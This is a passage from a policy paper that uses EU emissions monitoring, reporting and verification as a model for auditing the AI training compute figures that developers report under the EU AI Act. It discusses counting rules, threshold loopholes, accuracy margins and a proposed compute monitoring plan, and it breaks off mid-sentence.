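# Greenhouse gas monitoring, reporting and verification as a model for auditing AI training compute

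## The emissions reporting cycle and the claim a compute audit would test

Monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) is the set of rules under which companies quantify their greenhouse gas emissions, report them to a public body and have the report independently checked. Governments that put a price on emissions rely on MRV because the amount a company owes depends on a number the company itself produces. By early 2025, the world's 80 carbon pricing instruments covered roughly 28% of global emissions, according to *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues, 2026), a comparative study from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

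Some laws on artificial intelligence now also depend on a number that developers produce themselves, training compute, which is the amount of calculation that went into making an AI model. In the European Union, a developer whose model passes a set amount must tell the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. Whether MRV could serve as a pattern for checking that number depends on how MRV works, so this section first explains how it works for emissions. It focuses on the EU system because that is the oldest and largest of its kind, and other countries, including China, have borrowed from it.

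### One year in the EU emissions trading system

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) opened in 2005 and covers the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The EU sets a ceiling on total emissions and issues permits, called allowances, up to that ceiling. Each allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company that runs an emitting site (the operator) must hand in one allowance for every tonne the site (the installation) emitted, and it can buy or sell allowances to match. Officials sum up what the system has to guarantee as "A tonne must be a tonne!" Because all operators share one ceiling, an operator that underreports gains at the expense of the others as well as the climate.

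To report its 2026 emissions, the operator needed an approved monitoring plan before 1 January of that year. The plan fixes how the operator will measure and calculate its emissions. The authority, a public body in the operator's own country, checks the plan against EU rules before approving it. The plan forms part of the installation's emissions permit, and the operator cannot change it significantly without the authority's consent. *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), a European Commission guidance document for operators, describes the plan as the most important document an installation has. It typically covers the collection of meter readings and invoices, the sampling and laboratory analysis of fuels, the calibration of meters, the formulae, and the protection of stored data against manipulation. The verifier later judges the operator's report against the plan.

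Operators then monitor their emissions through the calendar year. The Commission advises them to hire their verifier, the independent firm that checks the report, early in that year. Some countries have had too few verifiers to meet demand between January and March, and a verifier hired early can do much of the work before the year ends.

In early 2027 the operator compiles its annual emissions report. The verifier examines it and gives an opinion, with reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence), on whether it contains a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter under the rules. By 31 March the operator must submit the verified report to the authority, and the verified total goes into the Union Registry, the electronic ledger in which operators hold their allowances. National authorities may set an earlier deadline for the report, but not before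 28 February. By 30 September the operator must surrender allowances equal to its verified emissions. The European Commission's *Annual compliance cycle* gives the March and September deadlines.

The reported emissions figure can still change after a verifier has approved it. Authorities may spot-check approved reports, EU law sets no deadline for corrections, and a correction can require the operator to surrender more allowances. If an operator files no report, or files one without a positive verification, the authority makes its own cautious estimate of the emissions. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty and still owes the missing ones.

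### Who answers to whom

Two EU regulations govern the cycle. The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation (2018/2066) covers plans, measurement and reports, and the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (2018/2067) covers verifiers and the bodies that supervise them. The Commission writes both regulations, and national authorities administer and enforce them.

The operator answers to the authority but also hires the verifier, which would be a weak arrangement if nobody supervised the verifier. A national accreditation body does this by recognising firms as competent and impartial for this kind of work and continuing to monitor them. Member states monitor their accreditation bodies, which also undergo peer evaluation through a European association. Dünnenberger and colleagues point out that the EU based this supervision on existing accreditation structures rather than creating new ones for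 carbon.

The authority and the accreditation body also have to keep each other informed, on a fixed calendar. Verifiers notify their accreditation body by 15 November each year. The accreditation body sends the authority a work programme by 31 December and a management report by 1 June, and the Commission recommends that the authority send its own information in return by 30 September. An authority that keeps finding errors in reports checked by one verifier therefore has a regular way to inform the body that supervises that verifier.

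The public authority makes the final decision on the operator's emissions total. It can inspect an installation, for instance to check whether the meters are the type named in the plan, and it can correct a total that a private verifier has accepted.

### How the EU got its first emissions data

The system has changed since 2005, when the EU introduced monitoring and the carbon price together, without a trial period of reporting. Governments therefore had no tested figures for individual installations when they decided how many allowances to hand out. Dünnenberger and colleagues report that Germany's estimate of the emissions its installations would have to cover was roughly 20 million tonnes too high, and that the country made allocation decisions that later proved wrong. Each overestimated tonne can become an extra allowance that someone can sell.

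The rules were also loose enough until 2012 that member states had wide room to interpret them, and some governments complained that laxer enforcement elsewhere put their own industries at a disadvantage. From 2013, two regulations with direct effect replaced much of that national discretion, and the current pair replaced them in 2018. Competitors' suspicion of each other's numbers did as much to tighten the system as environmental concern did.

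The EU now requires emissions reporting before it imposes compliance obligations. Shipping companies began reporting in 2018 and came under compliance obligations only in 2024. Waste incinerators already monitor and report under the ETS rules without having to surrender allowances. The delay gives regulators a baseline and operators time to learn. Dünnenberger and colleagues advise any government starting a carbon market to collect two to three years of data before attaching a price. One expert they interviewed, R. Geres, called the EU's resulting data set "one of the best information bases we can imagine", though this is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement of error.

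### Training compute and why laws use it

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, again and again until its outputs improve. The adjustments consist of arithmetic, and training compute is the total count of the arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways of estimating it. One starts from the hardware:

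C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration of use in seconds, H the theoretical peak speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. At the same speed and utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take about 18.5 million chip-hours.

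The other method starts from the model. For a common type of language model the total is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trained the model. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formulae are simple. The harder matter is which activities belong in the total, such as later fine-tuning or the generation of artificial training data, and the Commission's general rule is to include whatever contributes to the model's capabilities.

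Legislators want to know training compute because the figure is available early and gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the case. Across 231 language models, larger training runs were associated with better text prediction. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can test capabilities only once a model exists. Because compute costs money, a threshold falls mainly on the developers with the most resources. Outsiders could also, in principle, check hardware use without seeing how the model works.

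The first of these advantages is weakening. Compute predicts average performance better than performance on any particular task, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. They also get large gains from work done after the main training run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on such work. Even if an audit confirmed that a compute figure was perfectly accurate, the figure would therefore still be only a rough guide to risk.

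Erben and colleagues list outsiders' ability to check the number as an advantage of compute over other measures, but they also conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements. They found no standard method of measurement that works across different kinds of models, and they stress that both estimation methods yield approximations, since details such as driver settings and compiler optimisations affect the true count. Compute is checkable in the sense that physical evidence of it exists, but that doesn't settle who may examine the evidence.

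### What developers must report now

The main duty comes from the EU's AI Act. Under the July 2026 text, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold.

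Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, since they have to allocate chips in advance, and to keep tracking their use if the estimate falls below the threshold. The notification should give the amount in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer calculated it. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer can therefore exceed the threshold even though its estimate was below it and within the permitted margin. For example, a developer that expects to use 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to notify on that estimate, but the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25. The Act separately requires developers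 to document their training compute, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, can ask for the documentation.

Whether 10^25 is still the right threshold is disputed. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

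California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models they cover. The laws mainly require developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. A developer has to work out its training compute to know whether the laws apply, but neither law requires it to report the total to the state.

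None of these duties, European or American, requires an independent check of the compute figure. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord of September 2026, but that commitment is voluntary. In the EU, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand access to a model, including its source code and parameters, and may appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The regulation's open-ended list of kinds of access includes the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, but does not mention the training records from which an expert could reconstruct chip numbers, running time and utilisation. The Commission would more likely get those records through its general power to request information.

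The AI Office has only just begun to use that power. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before that, it had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes formal powers as a step for when such discussions fall short. The office also has limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, who have much more to examine than FLOP totals.

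A compute audit would therefore test a developer's claim about how many operations it used to train a model, which others must currently take on trust. Whether the developer has to notify anyone also depends on its own estimate of its compute, a problem that emissions authorities mostly avoid. A combustion site generally enters the EU ETS when the rated capacity of its equipment exceeds 20 megawatts, which an inspector can establish without trusting the emissions report. Erben and colleagues accordingly treat checking declared figures and detecting undeclared training runs as separate tasks, and MRV was built chiefly for the first. The question is which parts of the emissions regime, from the approved plan to the authority's power to overrule a verifier, would make a developer's compute figure trustworthy.

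## What is counted together, and how rules stop splitting below a threshold

Unless the law specifies which boilers to count together, an operator with 24 MW of boilers could get below the EU ETS's 20 MW threshold by declaring them as three small plants. EU law limits this by adding up capacity across the whole installation. Training compute needs a similar rule, since a developer can divide a training run among companies and data centres more easily than a factory can divide its boiler house.

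### What makes one installation

Article 3(e) of the ETS directive defines an installation as a stationary technical unit where one or more of the activities listed in Annex I, such as burning fuel, take place. The installation also includes directly associated activities that have a technical connection with the listed ones on that site and could affect emissions and pollution. In a 2016 judgment, cited in the glossary entry *installation*, the EU Court of Justice treated the coal store of a Dutch coal-fired power station as part of the installation. The central issue was self-heating, in which stored coal slowly oxidises and releases carbon dioxide before it is burned.

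The boundary therefore follows physical links that an inspector can see on site, such as a steam pipe or a conveyor belt. Drawing it still takes judgement, and guidance on related industrial emissions law, published on EUR-Lex, explains how to describe technical connections between units and when several installations make up a single facility.

### Adding up the boilers

The threshold applies to rated thermal input, the rate at which a unit can take in fuel energy at full load. Under the 2009 wording of Annex I to *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), the total includes all units in the installation that burn fuel, such as boilers, turbines, dryers and flares. It excludes units rated under 3 MW and units that burn only biomass. The EU has amended the directive since then, so an operator close to the threshold should check both exclusions against the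 consolidated text of 1 March 2024.

Three 8 MW boilers that feed one steam network on one site have a combined rating of 24 MW, so the installation falls under the ETS. If the same boilers were on three sites with no technical connection, each site would have only 8 MW and none would fall under the ETS, although the boilers would burn the same fuel and emit the same gas.

Once an installation passes a threshold, the 2009 wording covers all its fuel-burning units, including the small ones left out of the threshold calculation, except incinerators for hazardous or municipal waste. If the three-boiler site also has a 2 MW backup boiler, that boiler doesn't count toward the 24 MW, but the operator has to report its emissions.

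The 3 MW cut-off saves authorities from cataloguing every small heater, but it also gives operators a reason to buy units just below it. Ten boilers of 2.9 MW have a combined rating of 29 MW, none of which counts towards the site's total, whereas seven boilers of 3 MW count as 21 MW and bring the site into the system.

The original directive also made the total depend on who ran the equipment. *Annex I* (2003) added capacities together where "one operator" carried out several activities of the same kind in the same installation or on the same site. An operator could try to avoid this by dividing a site between two companies. *Annex I* (2018) adds together the capacities of activities of the same kind within an installation and doesn't mention the operator.

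Ownership can still matter. In *Granarolo* (Case C-617/19, decided in 2021), an Italian dairy company had sold a combined heat and power unit on its factory site to an energy company, which agreed to supply the factory with the unit's output. The Court of Justice held that the dairy could have its emissions permit updated, provided that the unit and the dairy's boilers did not form a single installation and that the dairy no longer operated the unit. Even after a sale, the authority must therefore check whether the two plants are technically a single installation. We can't tell from one case how often operators restructure sites to stay under 20 MW, and such a sale may have ordinary commercial reasons.

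Installations can also fall below the threshold for reasons other than avoidance. The directive's consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) provides separately for installations that drop below 20 MW because they changed their production processes to reduce emissions.

### The model in place of the site

The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to each model, so the counterpart of the installation boundary is a rule about which computation counts toward one model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start the count at the large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that builds a model's general abilities. Later work on the model by the developer, or by others on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A developer therefore can't restart the count by renaming an updated version.

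The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the law, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they do not bind the courts. In May 2026 the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. A review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

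The guidelines' general rule of inclusion has several exceptions:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
| Past training of weights that the developer merged or reused | Training of parent models used in distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
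| Fine-tuning and other later training by the developer | Training of auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. The Commission also leaves out calculations that a developer repeats to save memory.

### Merged models

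Developers can combine the weights (the trained parameters) of several models into one. Suppose a developer merges three models, each trained from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The guidelines count the compute of all three together, like three boilers on one steam network. The merged model therefore has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission.

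The answer changes if the models share a base model. Developers often train one base model and then specialise copies of it. If the base took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three copies took another 10^24, each copy's total is again 4 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which gives 6 × 10^24 for the merged model, well under the threshold. An auditor would therefore need to know how the models are related as well as how much compute went into each.

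Erben and colleagues would be more lenient when a developer builds a larger model from existing ones, for instance by using them as the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each input. Such a model may draw mostly on abilities that its components already had. They suggest counting only the component with the most compute, so three separately trained components of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 4 × 10^24. They acknowledge that a developer could then hide FLOP by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's guidelines prevent this by including the compute used to produce reused weights.

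A developer could also keep three models separate and send each question to whichever is best at it, which is the closest parallel to boilers on unconnected sites. Erben and colleagues would not add up the models' compute, because this arrangement changes no parameters. They expect little harm, since a group of models is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members does.

### Synthetic data, distillation and failed experiments

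A training compute total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to generate training data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go from games against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search that produced each training move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Leaving out the search would remove more than 99% of the total.

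The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data. They argued that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced a text, and that a developer who makes its own data should not face a higher count than one who buys it. They acknowledged that recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

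A weakness of the Commission's compromise is that a developer could bring a model below the threshold by publishing the data it generated, which wouldn't change what the model can do. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to update parameters and 3 × 10^24 to generate private data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If it made the data publicly accessible, the 3 × 10^24 would no longer count and the model would fall below the threshold. Publication would also give competitors the data, which probably deters most developers.

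Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer could train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and use it to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model's total includes its own training and the generation of any private data, but not the parent's training, even though it has gained some of the parent's ability. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but it would need a reason other than the compute figure.

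Failed experiments are hard to tell apart from productive work. Computation spent on samples that a developer discards while building a useful dataset counts, but computation spent on a failed data-generation experiment whose results the developer throws away does not. Both may use the same amount, and the developer decides afterwards which description fits. Emissions law has a comparable exclusion for installations, or parts of them, that operators use for research, development and testing of new products. An inspector can visit a test rig and see what it is connected to. But a cluster that runs failed experiments in March can run the final training in April, and hardware measurements alone cannot show which purpose a given operation served, as Erben and colleagues note. The auditor would also need records that the developer made at the time.

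### Runs divided among companies

The AI Act counts compute by model, so dividing the hardware does not by itself reduce the total. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among three cloud companies. Each company would record 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer would still have to notify the Commission. Unlike the three unconnected boiler sites, which are lawfully outside the ETS, the divided training run is still covered by the AI Act, but no cloud company could detect it from its own records.

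Erben and colleagues note that a determined developer could evade checks based on cloud records by splitting training between cloud companies. Splitting a single pre-training run would be awkward, because these runs normally use thousands of chips on a fast shared network. Moving whole stages, such as data generation or fine-tuning, to another company is much easier.

The United States had a rule based on physical connection. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre joined by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, which is close to the ETS idea of technical connection. A cluster just below the capacity threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and one a tenth of the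 size would take about a month. A capacity threshold can help authorities find large clusters, but a developer can stay below it by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, company A counts as the developer if company B develops a model on its behalf and A places it on the market. For a consortium, the developer is usually the coordinator. A parent company therefore gains nothing by having a subsidiary do part of the training on its behalf, but it might gain something if the subsidiary could pass as an independent company that had modified the parent's model.

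That is because the guidelines treat independent modifiers more leniently. Under an indicative test, a modifier becomes the developer of the modified model, with a developer's duties, only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission wants to spare the many companies that make modest adjustments to other people's models. If the original model already counts as posing systemic risk, a modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold must notify the Commission.

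A chain of modifiers can defeat this test. Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies B, C and D then train it further in turn, each adding 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Each addition is less than a third of the original compute, so none of the three becomes the developer under the test. Training the final model took 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and nobody has had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still look at the case individually or designate the model, but only if it learned of it.

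### Lineage with an ownership test

A rule based on lineage would close this gap. A model's total would be the compute of every training step in the history of its weights, with each step counted once, no matter who carried it out. In the example, D would have to notify the Commission, because its addition takes the total past 10^25. For training that passes between companies, Erben and colleagues similarly recommend notification once the original training plus the enhancement is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

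Applied strictly, such a rule would be harsh on those who make small modifications. A university group that fine-tuned a model just under the threshold could push it over with a trivial amount of compute. Legislators could exempt additions below a fixed amount, for example 10^23 FLOP, which would spare the university and still cover D. The exemption would need an ownership test that counts companies under common control as one, so that they can't each claim it for part of the same work.

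Compute could not be grouped by owner instead of by lineage, because a large company trains many unrelated models and their combined compute would describe none of them. Ownership can, however, show whether two supposedly independent companies are really one. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, including their corporate structure and beneficial owners, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They find it unclear whether the AI Act provides the legal authority for this, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

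Lineage also depends on information that modifiers may not have. Under the guidelines, a modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it compares its own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original counts as posing systemic risk. Otherwise it uses a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, B's addition of 1.9 × 10^24 would far exceed that lower figure, so B would become the developer if it could not find out how much compute A had used. B would then have duties of its own but still no way to calculate the model's total compute. It could calculate the total if developers had to pass on a cumulative compute figure and a list of ancestor models with any weights they release. An auditor could check that list against the training records of each company named in it. But an ancestor missing from the list may leave no trace comparable to the steam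 pipe between two boilers, which an inspector can find even if the operator leaves it out of the plan.

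## Approved monitoring plans and accuracy tiers

An approved monitoring plan fixes an operator's measuring method in advance. Without one, the operator could wait until the year ended and use whichever meter had read lower, its own or the fuel supplier's, and so lower its emissions total without falsifying a reading. EU rules also set how accurate each measurement must be, because the operator has to surrender an exact number of allowances, not a range. Developers who estimate training compute work under much looser rules, since they choose their own method and judge its accuracy themselves.

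### What a monitoring plan contains

A monitoring plan describes the site and lists everything on it that emits greenhouse gas. It also lists the source streams, which are the fuels, raw materials and products whose flow through the site determines its emissions. For each stream, the plan states which meter, invoice or laboratory supplies the figures, which formula uses them and what accuracy the operator achieves. The operator attaches evidence that its instruments are that accurate. The UK government's *UKETS01 MRR* (2025), guidance for the closely related British system, tells operators to have a plan ready before any regulated activity starts, which can be as early as the commissioning of new equipment.

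The plan then describes how data gets from the meter to the annual report, with details of who takes which figure from where, what they do with it and who receives the result. The European Commission expects people to make mistakes, such as copying and pasting the wrong number. The operator therefore rates the risk of error at each step and adds controls, for instance a check by a second employee or a search for gaps and duplicates in a spreadsheet. It repeats this until it considers the remaining risk low enough, and submits the results to the authority with the plan.

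Operators put routines that change frequently into written procedures, which the plan only summarises. The Commission gives the example of a plant that burns many kinds of waste. If each kind were a separate source stream, the operator would need a new approval whenever an unfamiliar type arrived. Instead, staff at the gate report every delivery to a shift manager, who checks it against a list of permitted types. Unlisted waste goes into storage until someone has determined its properties, and the operator sends the authority a list of new materials every November. The operator can rewrite such a procedure without approval, provided it still matches the summary in the plan. The authority can request the full text, and the operator must show it to the verifier.

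### Changing and improving the plan

Significant changes to a monitoring plan need fresh approval. EU law's non-exhaustive list of such changes includes a new source stream, a change of accuracy tier, a switch between calculating emissions and measuring them in the stack, and a new sampling or calibration method that directly affects accuracy. For smaller changes, the operator only has to notify the authority, which may allow the year's notifications to be submitted together by 31 December. An operator in doubt must treat the change as significant.

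A site can change before the authority has approved a new monitoring plan. If the operator can reasonably expect approval, for instance because it will measure a new fuel the same way as similar fuels, it applies the new plan at once. If it is unsure, it monitors under the old and new plans in parallel, then uses only the new plan's data once the authority has approved that plan. The operator must also keep a complete history of the plan's versions so that a verifier can tell which rules applied on any date.

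Operators must look for improvements even when nothing at the site has changed. They submit an improvement report every two years for sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, every three years for sites above 50,000 tonnes and every five years for smaller ones. In each report, an operator that falls short of the required accuracy must either propose a timetable for reaching it or show again that doing so is technically impossible or too expensive. If the verifier recommends improvements, the operator must also submit a separate report, normally by 30 June of the same year, unless it has already submitted a revised plan that addresses the recommendations.

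### How a site gets its tiers

A tier is a defined level of accuracy for one measured quantity, and higher tiers are stricter. For the amount of fuel burned in a year, the permitted uncertainty is 7.5% at tier 1, 5% at tier 2, 2.5% at tier 3 and 1.5% at tier 4. Uncertainty here means a range around the reported value that should contain the true value with 95% confidence. It must include error from the meter, its calibration and the way staff use it. Other quantities, such as a fuel's energy content, have their own tiers.

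The operator first places the whole site in a category according to its average annual emissions:

| Category | Tonnes per year | Required tier for major streams | Lower tier allowed if cost or feasibility justifies it | Limit for the whole site under a fall-back method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 | A minimum set in an annex | Up to two tiers lower | 7.5% |
| B | 50,000 to 500,000 | The highest | Up to two tiers lower | 5% |
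| C | Above 500,000 | The highest | One tier lower | 2.5% |

The operator then sorts the source streams by size. Streams can count as minor if together they emit less than 5,000 tonnes a year or less than 10% of the site's total (up to 100,000 tonnes), whichever is more. The limits for the smallest class, de minimis, are 1,000 tonnes or 2% (up to 20,000 tonnes). All other streams are major. For minor streams, the operator may use tier 1 if higher tiers are unfeasible or too expensive. For de minimis streams, it may use a cautious estimate if meeting a tier would take extra effort.

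The Commission gives the example of a hypothetical steel site with total flows of 559,000 tonnes, which puts it in category C. Natural gas accounts for 100,000 tonnes, electronic scrap for 50,000, and pig iron, alloying elements, iron scrap and steel products for a combined 9,000. The rest comes from a coal boiler with instruments in its stack. The electronic scrap can be classed as minor because it is below 10% of the total (55,900 tonnes), and the four smallest streams can be classed as de minimis because together they are below 2% (11,180 tonnes). The natural gas is a major stream and needs the highest tier. An error in the gas quantity could shift the result by 1,500 tonnes at tier 4, compared with 7,500 tonnes at tier 1.

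The electronic scrap varies so much in composition that the operator can't apply the tiers to it. The operator may propose its own fall-back method, but only if it can't reach even tier 1 at reasonable cost, either by calculation or by measurement in the stack. It must then show every year that the uncertainty of the whole site's emissions stays below the limit in the last column.

Proving a meter's accuracy is often easy, because national weights-and-measures law already covers many meters used in trade, and the authority accepts the error this law permits as the meter's uncertainty. An operator can also rely on a supplier's invoices if it shows that the two companies are independent.

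### Pleading unreasonable cost

An operator that wants a lower tier on grounds of cost has to pass a calculation. The authority treats an improvement as reasonable if

C < P × E × (U₁ − U₂)

Here C is the extra annual cost, P is a fixed price per tonne, and E is the stream's average annual emissions over the last three years. U₁ is the operator's current uncertainty, and U₂ is the uncertainty limit of the tier it would reach. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Unreasonable costs* gives P as €80 since January 2024.

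Suppose an operator has to replace a worn-out meter on a stream that emits 120,000 tonnes a year. One model costs €40,000 and has an uncertainty of 2.8%, which meets tier 2. A better one costs €70,000 and meets tier 3. Spread over five years of use, the extra €30,000 comes to €6,000 a year. The benefit is €80 × 120,000 × (0.028 − 0.025), or €28,800 a year, so the authority can require the better meter.

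The fixed price strongly affects the outcome. An older version of *Article 18 Unreasonable costs*, kept in UK law, sets it at €20. At that price, the benefit in the example would be €7,200, just above the cost, and an operator with a stream of 90,000 tonnes could have kept the cheaper meter. For improvements that have no direct effect on the uncertainty figure, such as more frequent fuel sampling, the law sets the assumed gain at 1%. Improvement costs that total less than €4,000 a year always count as reasonable, except at sites with low emissions, where the limit is €1,000.

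These rules may become simpler. The European Commission promises targeted simplification in *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), but the example it gives is about monitoring in aviation and shipping.

### What a 30% margin means near a threshold

The European Commission allows a 30% margin on the training compute figure that developers report, and requires them to document their method, its assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission says the margin is wide because precise figures are hard to get, for example when a developer estimates compute before training is complete.

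The closest equivalent in the ETS is the fall-back limit, because it also applies to a total. A margin of 30% is four times the limit for category A sites and twelve times the limit for category C. The ETS limits are also set at 95% confidence. The Commission's AI guidelines give no confidence level, so two developers could both promise 30% and mean different things. Most importantly, nobody approves the developer's method before the developer uses it.

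Suppose a developer reports a total of R. The true total could be as high as 1.3R, so the report rules out a value above 10^25 FLOP only if

R ≤ 10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24

The true total could also be as low as 0.7R, so it is certain to exceed the threshold only if R is above about 1.4 × 10^25. If R is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. With an uncertainty of 5%, this range would shrink to between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25.

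A single assumption can use up the whole margin. For example, a developer might run 10,000 chips for 27 days, with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip (a figure from one of the Commission's own examples). If it assumes that the chips achieve 35% of their peak, the total is 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP and it has nothing to notify. At 45%, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and it would have to notify. Because the two results are within 30% of each other, the developer could report the lower one in good faith even if the higher one were true. It could also try several assumptions and keep the most convenient.

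The margin of error does less harm far from the threshold. A developer that reports 5 × 10^25 has the same duties whether the true figure is 3.5 × 10^25 or 6.5 × 10^25. But other companies may depend on the reported figure, because the one-third test for modifiers is based on it. If the original developer reports 6 × 10^24, a modifier can add just under 2 × 10^24 without taking on any duties. If the true figure was 10% lower, at 5.4 × 10^24, the limit should have been 1.8 × 10^24.

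### A monitoring plan for a training run

A developer could file a monitoring plan before the main run, as an operator does before the year begins. The AI Act doesn't require this, but the AI Office encourages informal cooperation during training, so developers could begin voluntarily. Most parts of an emissions plan have a counterpart:

| Emissions monitoring plan | Compute monitoring plan |
|---|---|
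| Site boundary and emission sources | The model, any earlier models whose weights it reuses, and the clusters that will train it |
| Source streams, by size | Pre-training, later training, generation of private data and reused weights, by expected FLOP |
| Meters and their calibration | Job logs, chip counts and utilisation readings, checked against a test job of known size |
| Formulae | The estimation method for each activity, including rules for discarded work |
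| Data flow | Who extracts the logs, who adds them up and where the originals stay |
| Controls | A second estimate by the other method, and comparison with cloud invoices |
| Written procedures | How staff label each job before it starts |

Staff would label each job before it ran, much as the shift manager checks waste at the gate, and any job without a label would count toward the total. This would stop a developer from deciding afterwards that a job was a failed experiment and leaving it out. A developer could still mislabel jobs on purpose, but it would have to do so before knowing whether it needed to lower its total.

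Erben and colleagues list possible ways to verify a declared figure, including checking that the hardware and architecture methods agree. Cloud invoices would add outside evidence if the cloud provider was independent of the developer, as the ETS requires of fuel suppliers. A developer that trains in its own data centres has no such invoices. No weights-and-measures office certifies readings of chip utilisation, so the developer would have to prove that the readings are accurate.

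In the ETS, accuracy requirements tighten with size because every misstated tonne costs the same, and large sites can misstate more of them. Under a threshold rule an error matters most close to the threshold, so compute tiers should depend mainly on that distance. For the EU threshold they might look like this:

| Expected total (FLOP) | Permitted uncertainty, at 95% confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
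| Below 5 × 10^24 | 30% | One documented method |
| 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^24 | 15% | One method, based on logs |
| 8 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 | 5% | Both methods, with any gap explained |
| Above 1.25 × 10^25 | 15% | One method, based on logs |

These limits are tight enough to show which side of the threshold a model is on, except within the 5% band. A reported figure between 9.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 would leave doubt, so the law could treat such a model as above the threshold. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, the strict band would move with it. Legislators could also tighten the limit for the largest runs, whose developers can best afford careful records.

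The percentages are illustrative. By the end of a standard run, a developer should know the number of parameters and training tokens almost exactly, so 5% looks achievable. Erben and colleagues caution that compute is harder to estimate for complex architectures, so regulators would need to test such a limit on real runs before writing it into law.

As in the ETS, most of the effort should go into the largest activity. Suppose pre-training makes up 90% of a total and the developer knows it to within 3%. Data generation makes up 8%, known to within 20%, and fine-tuning 2%, known to within 50%. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the total is

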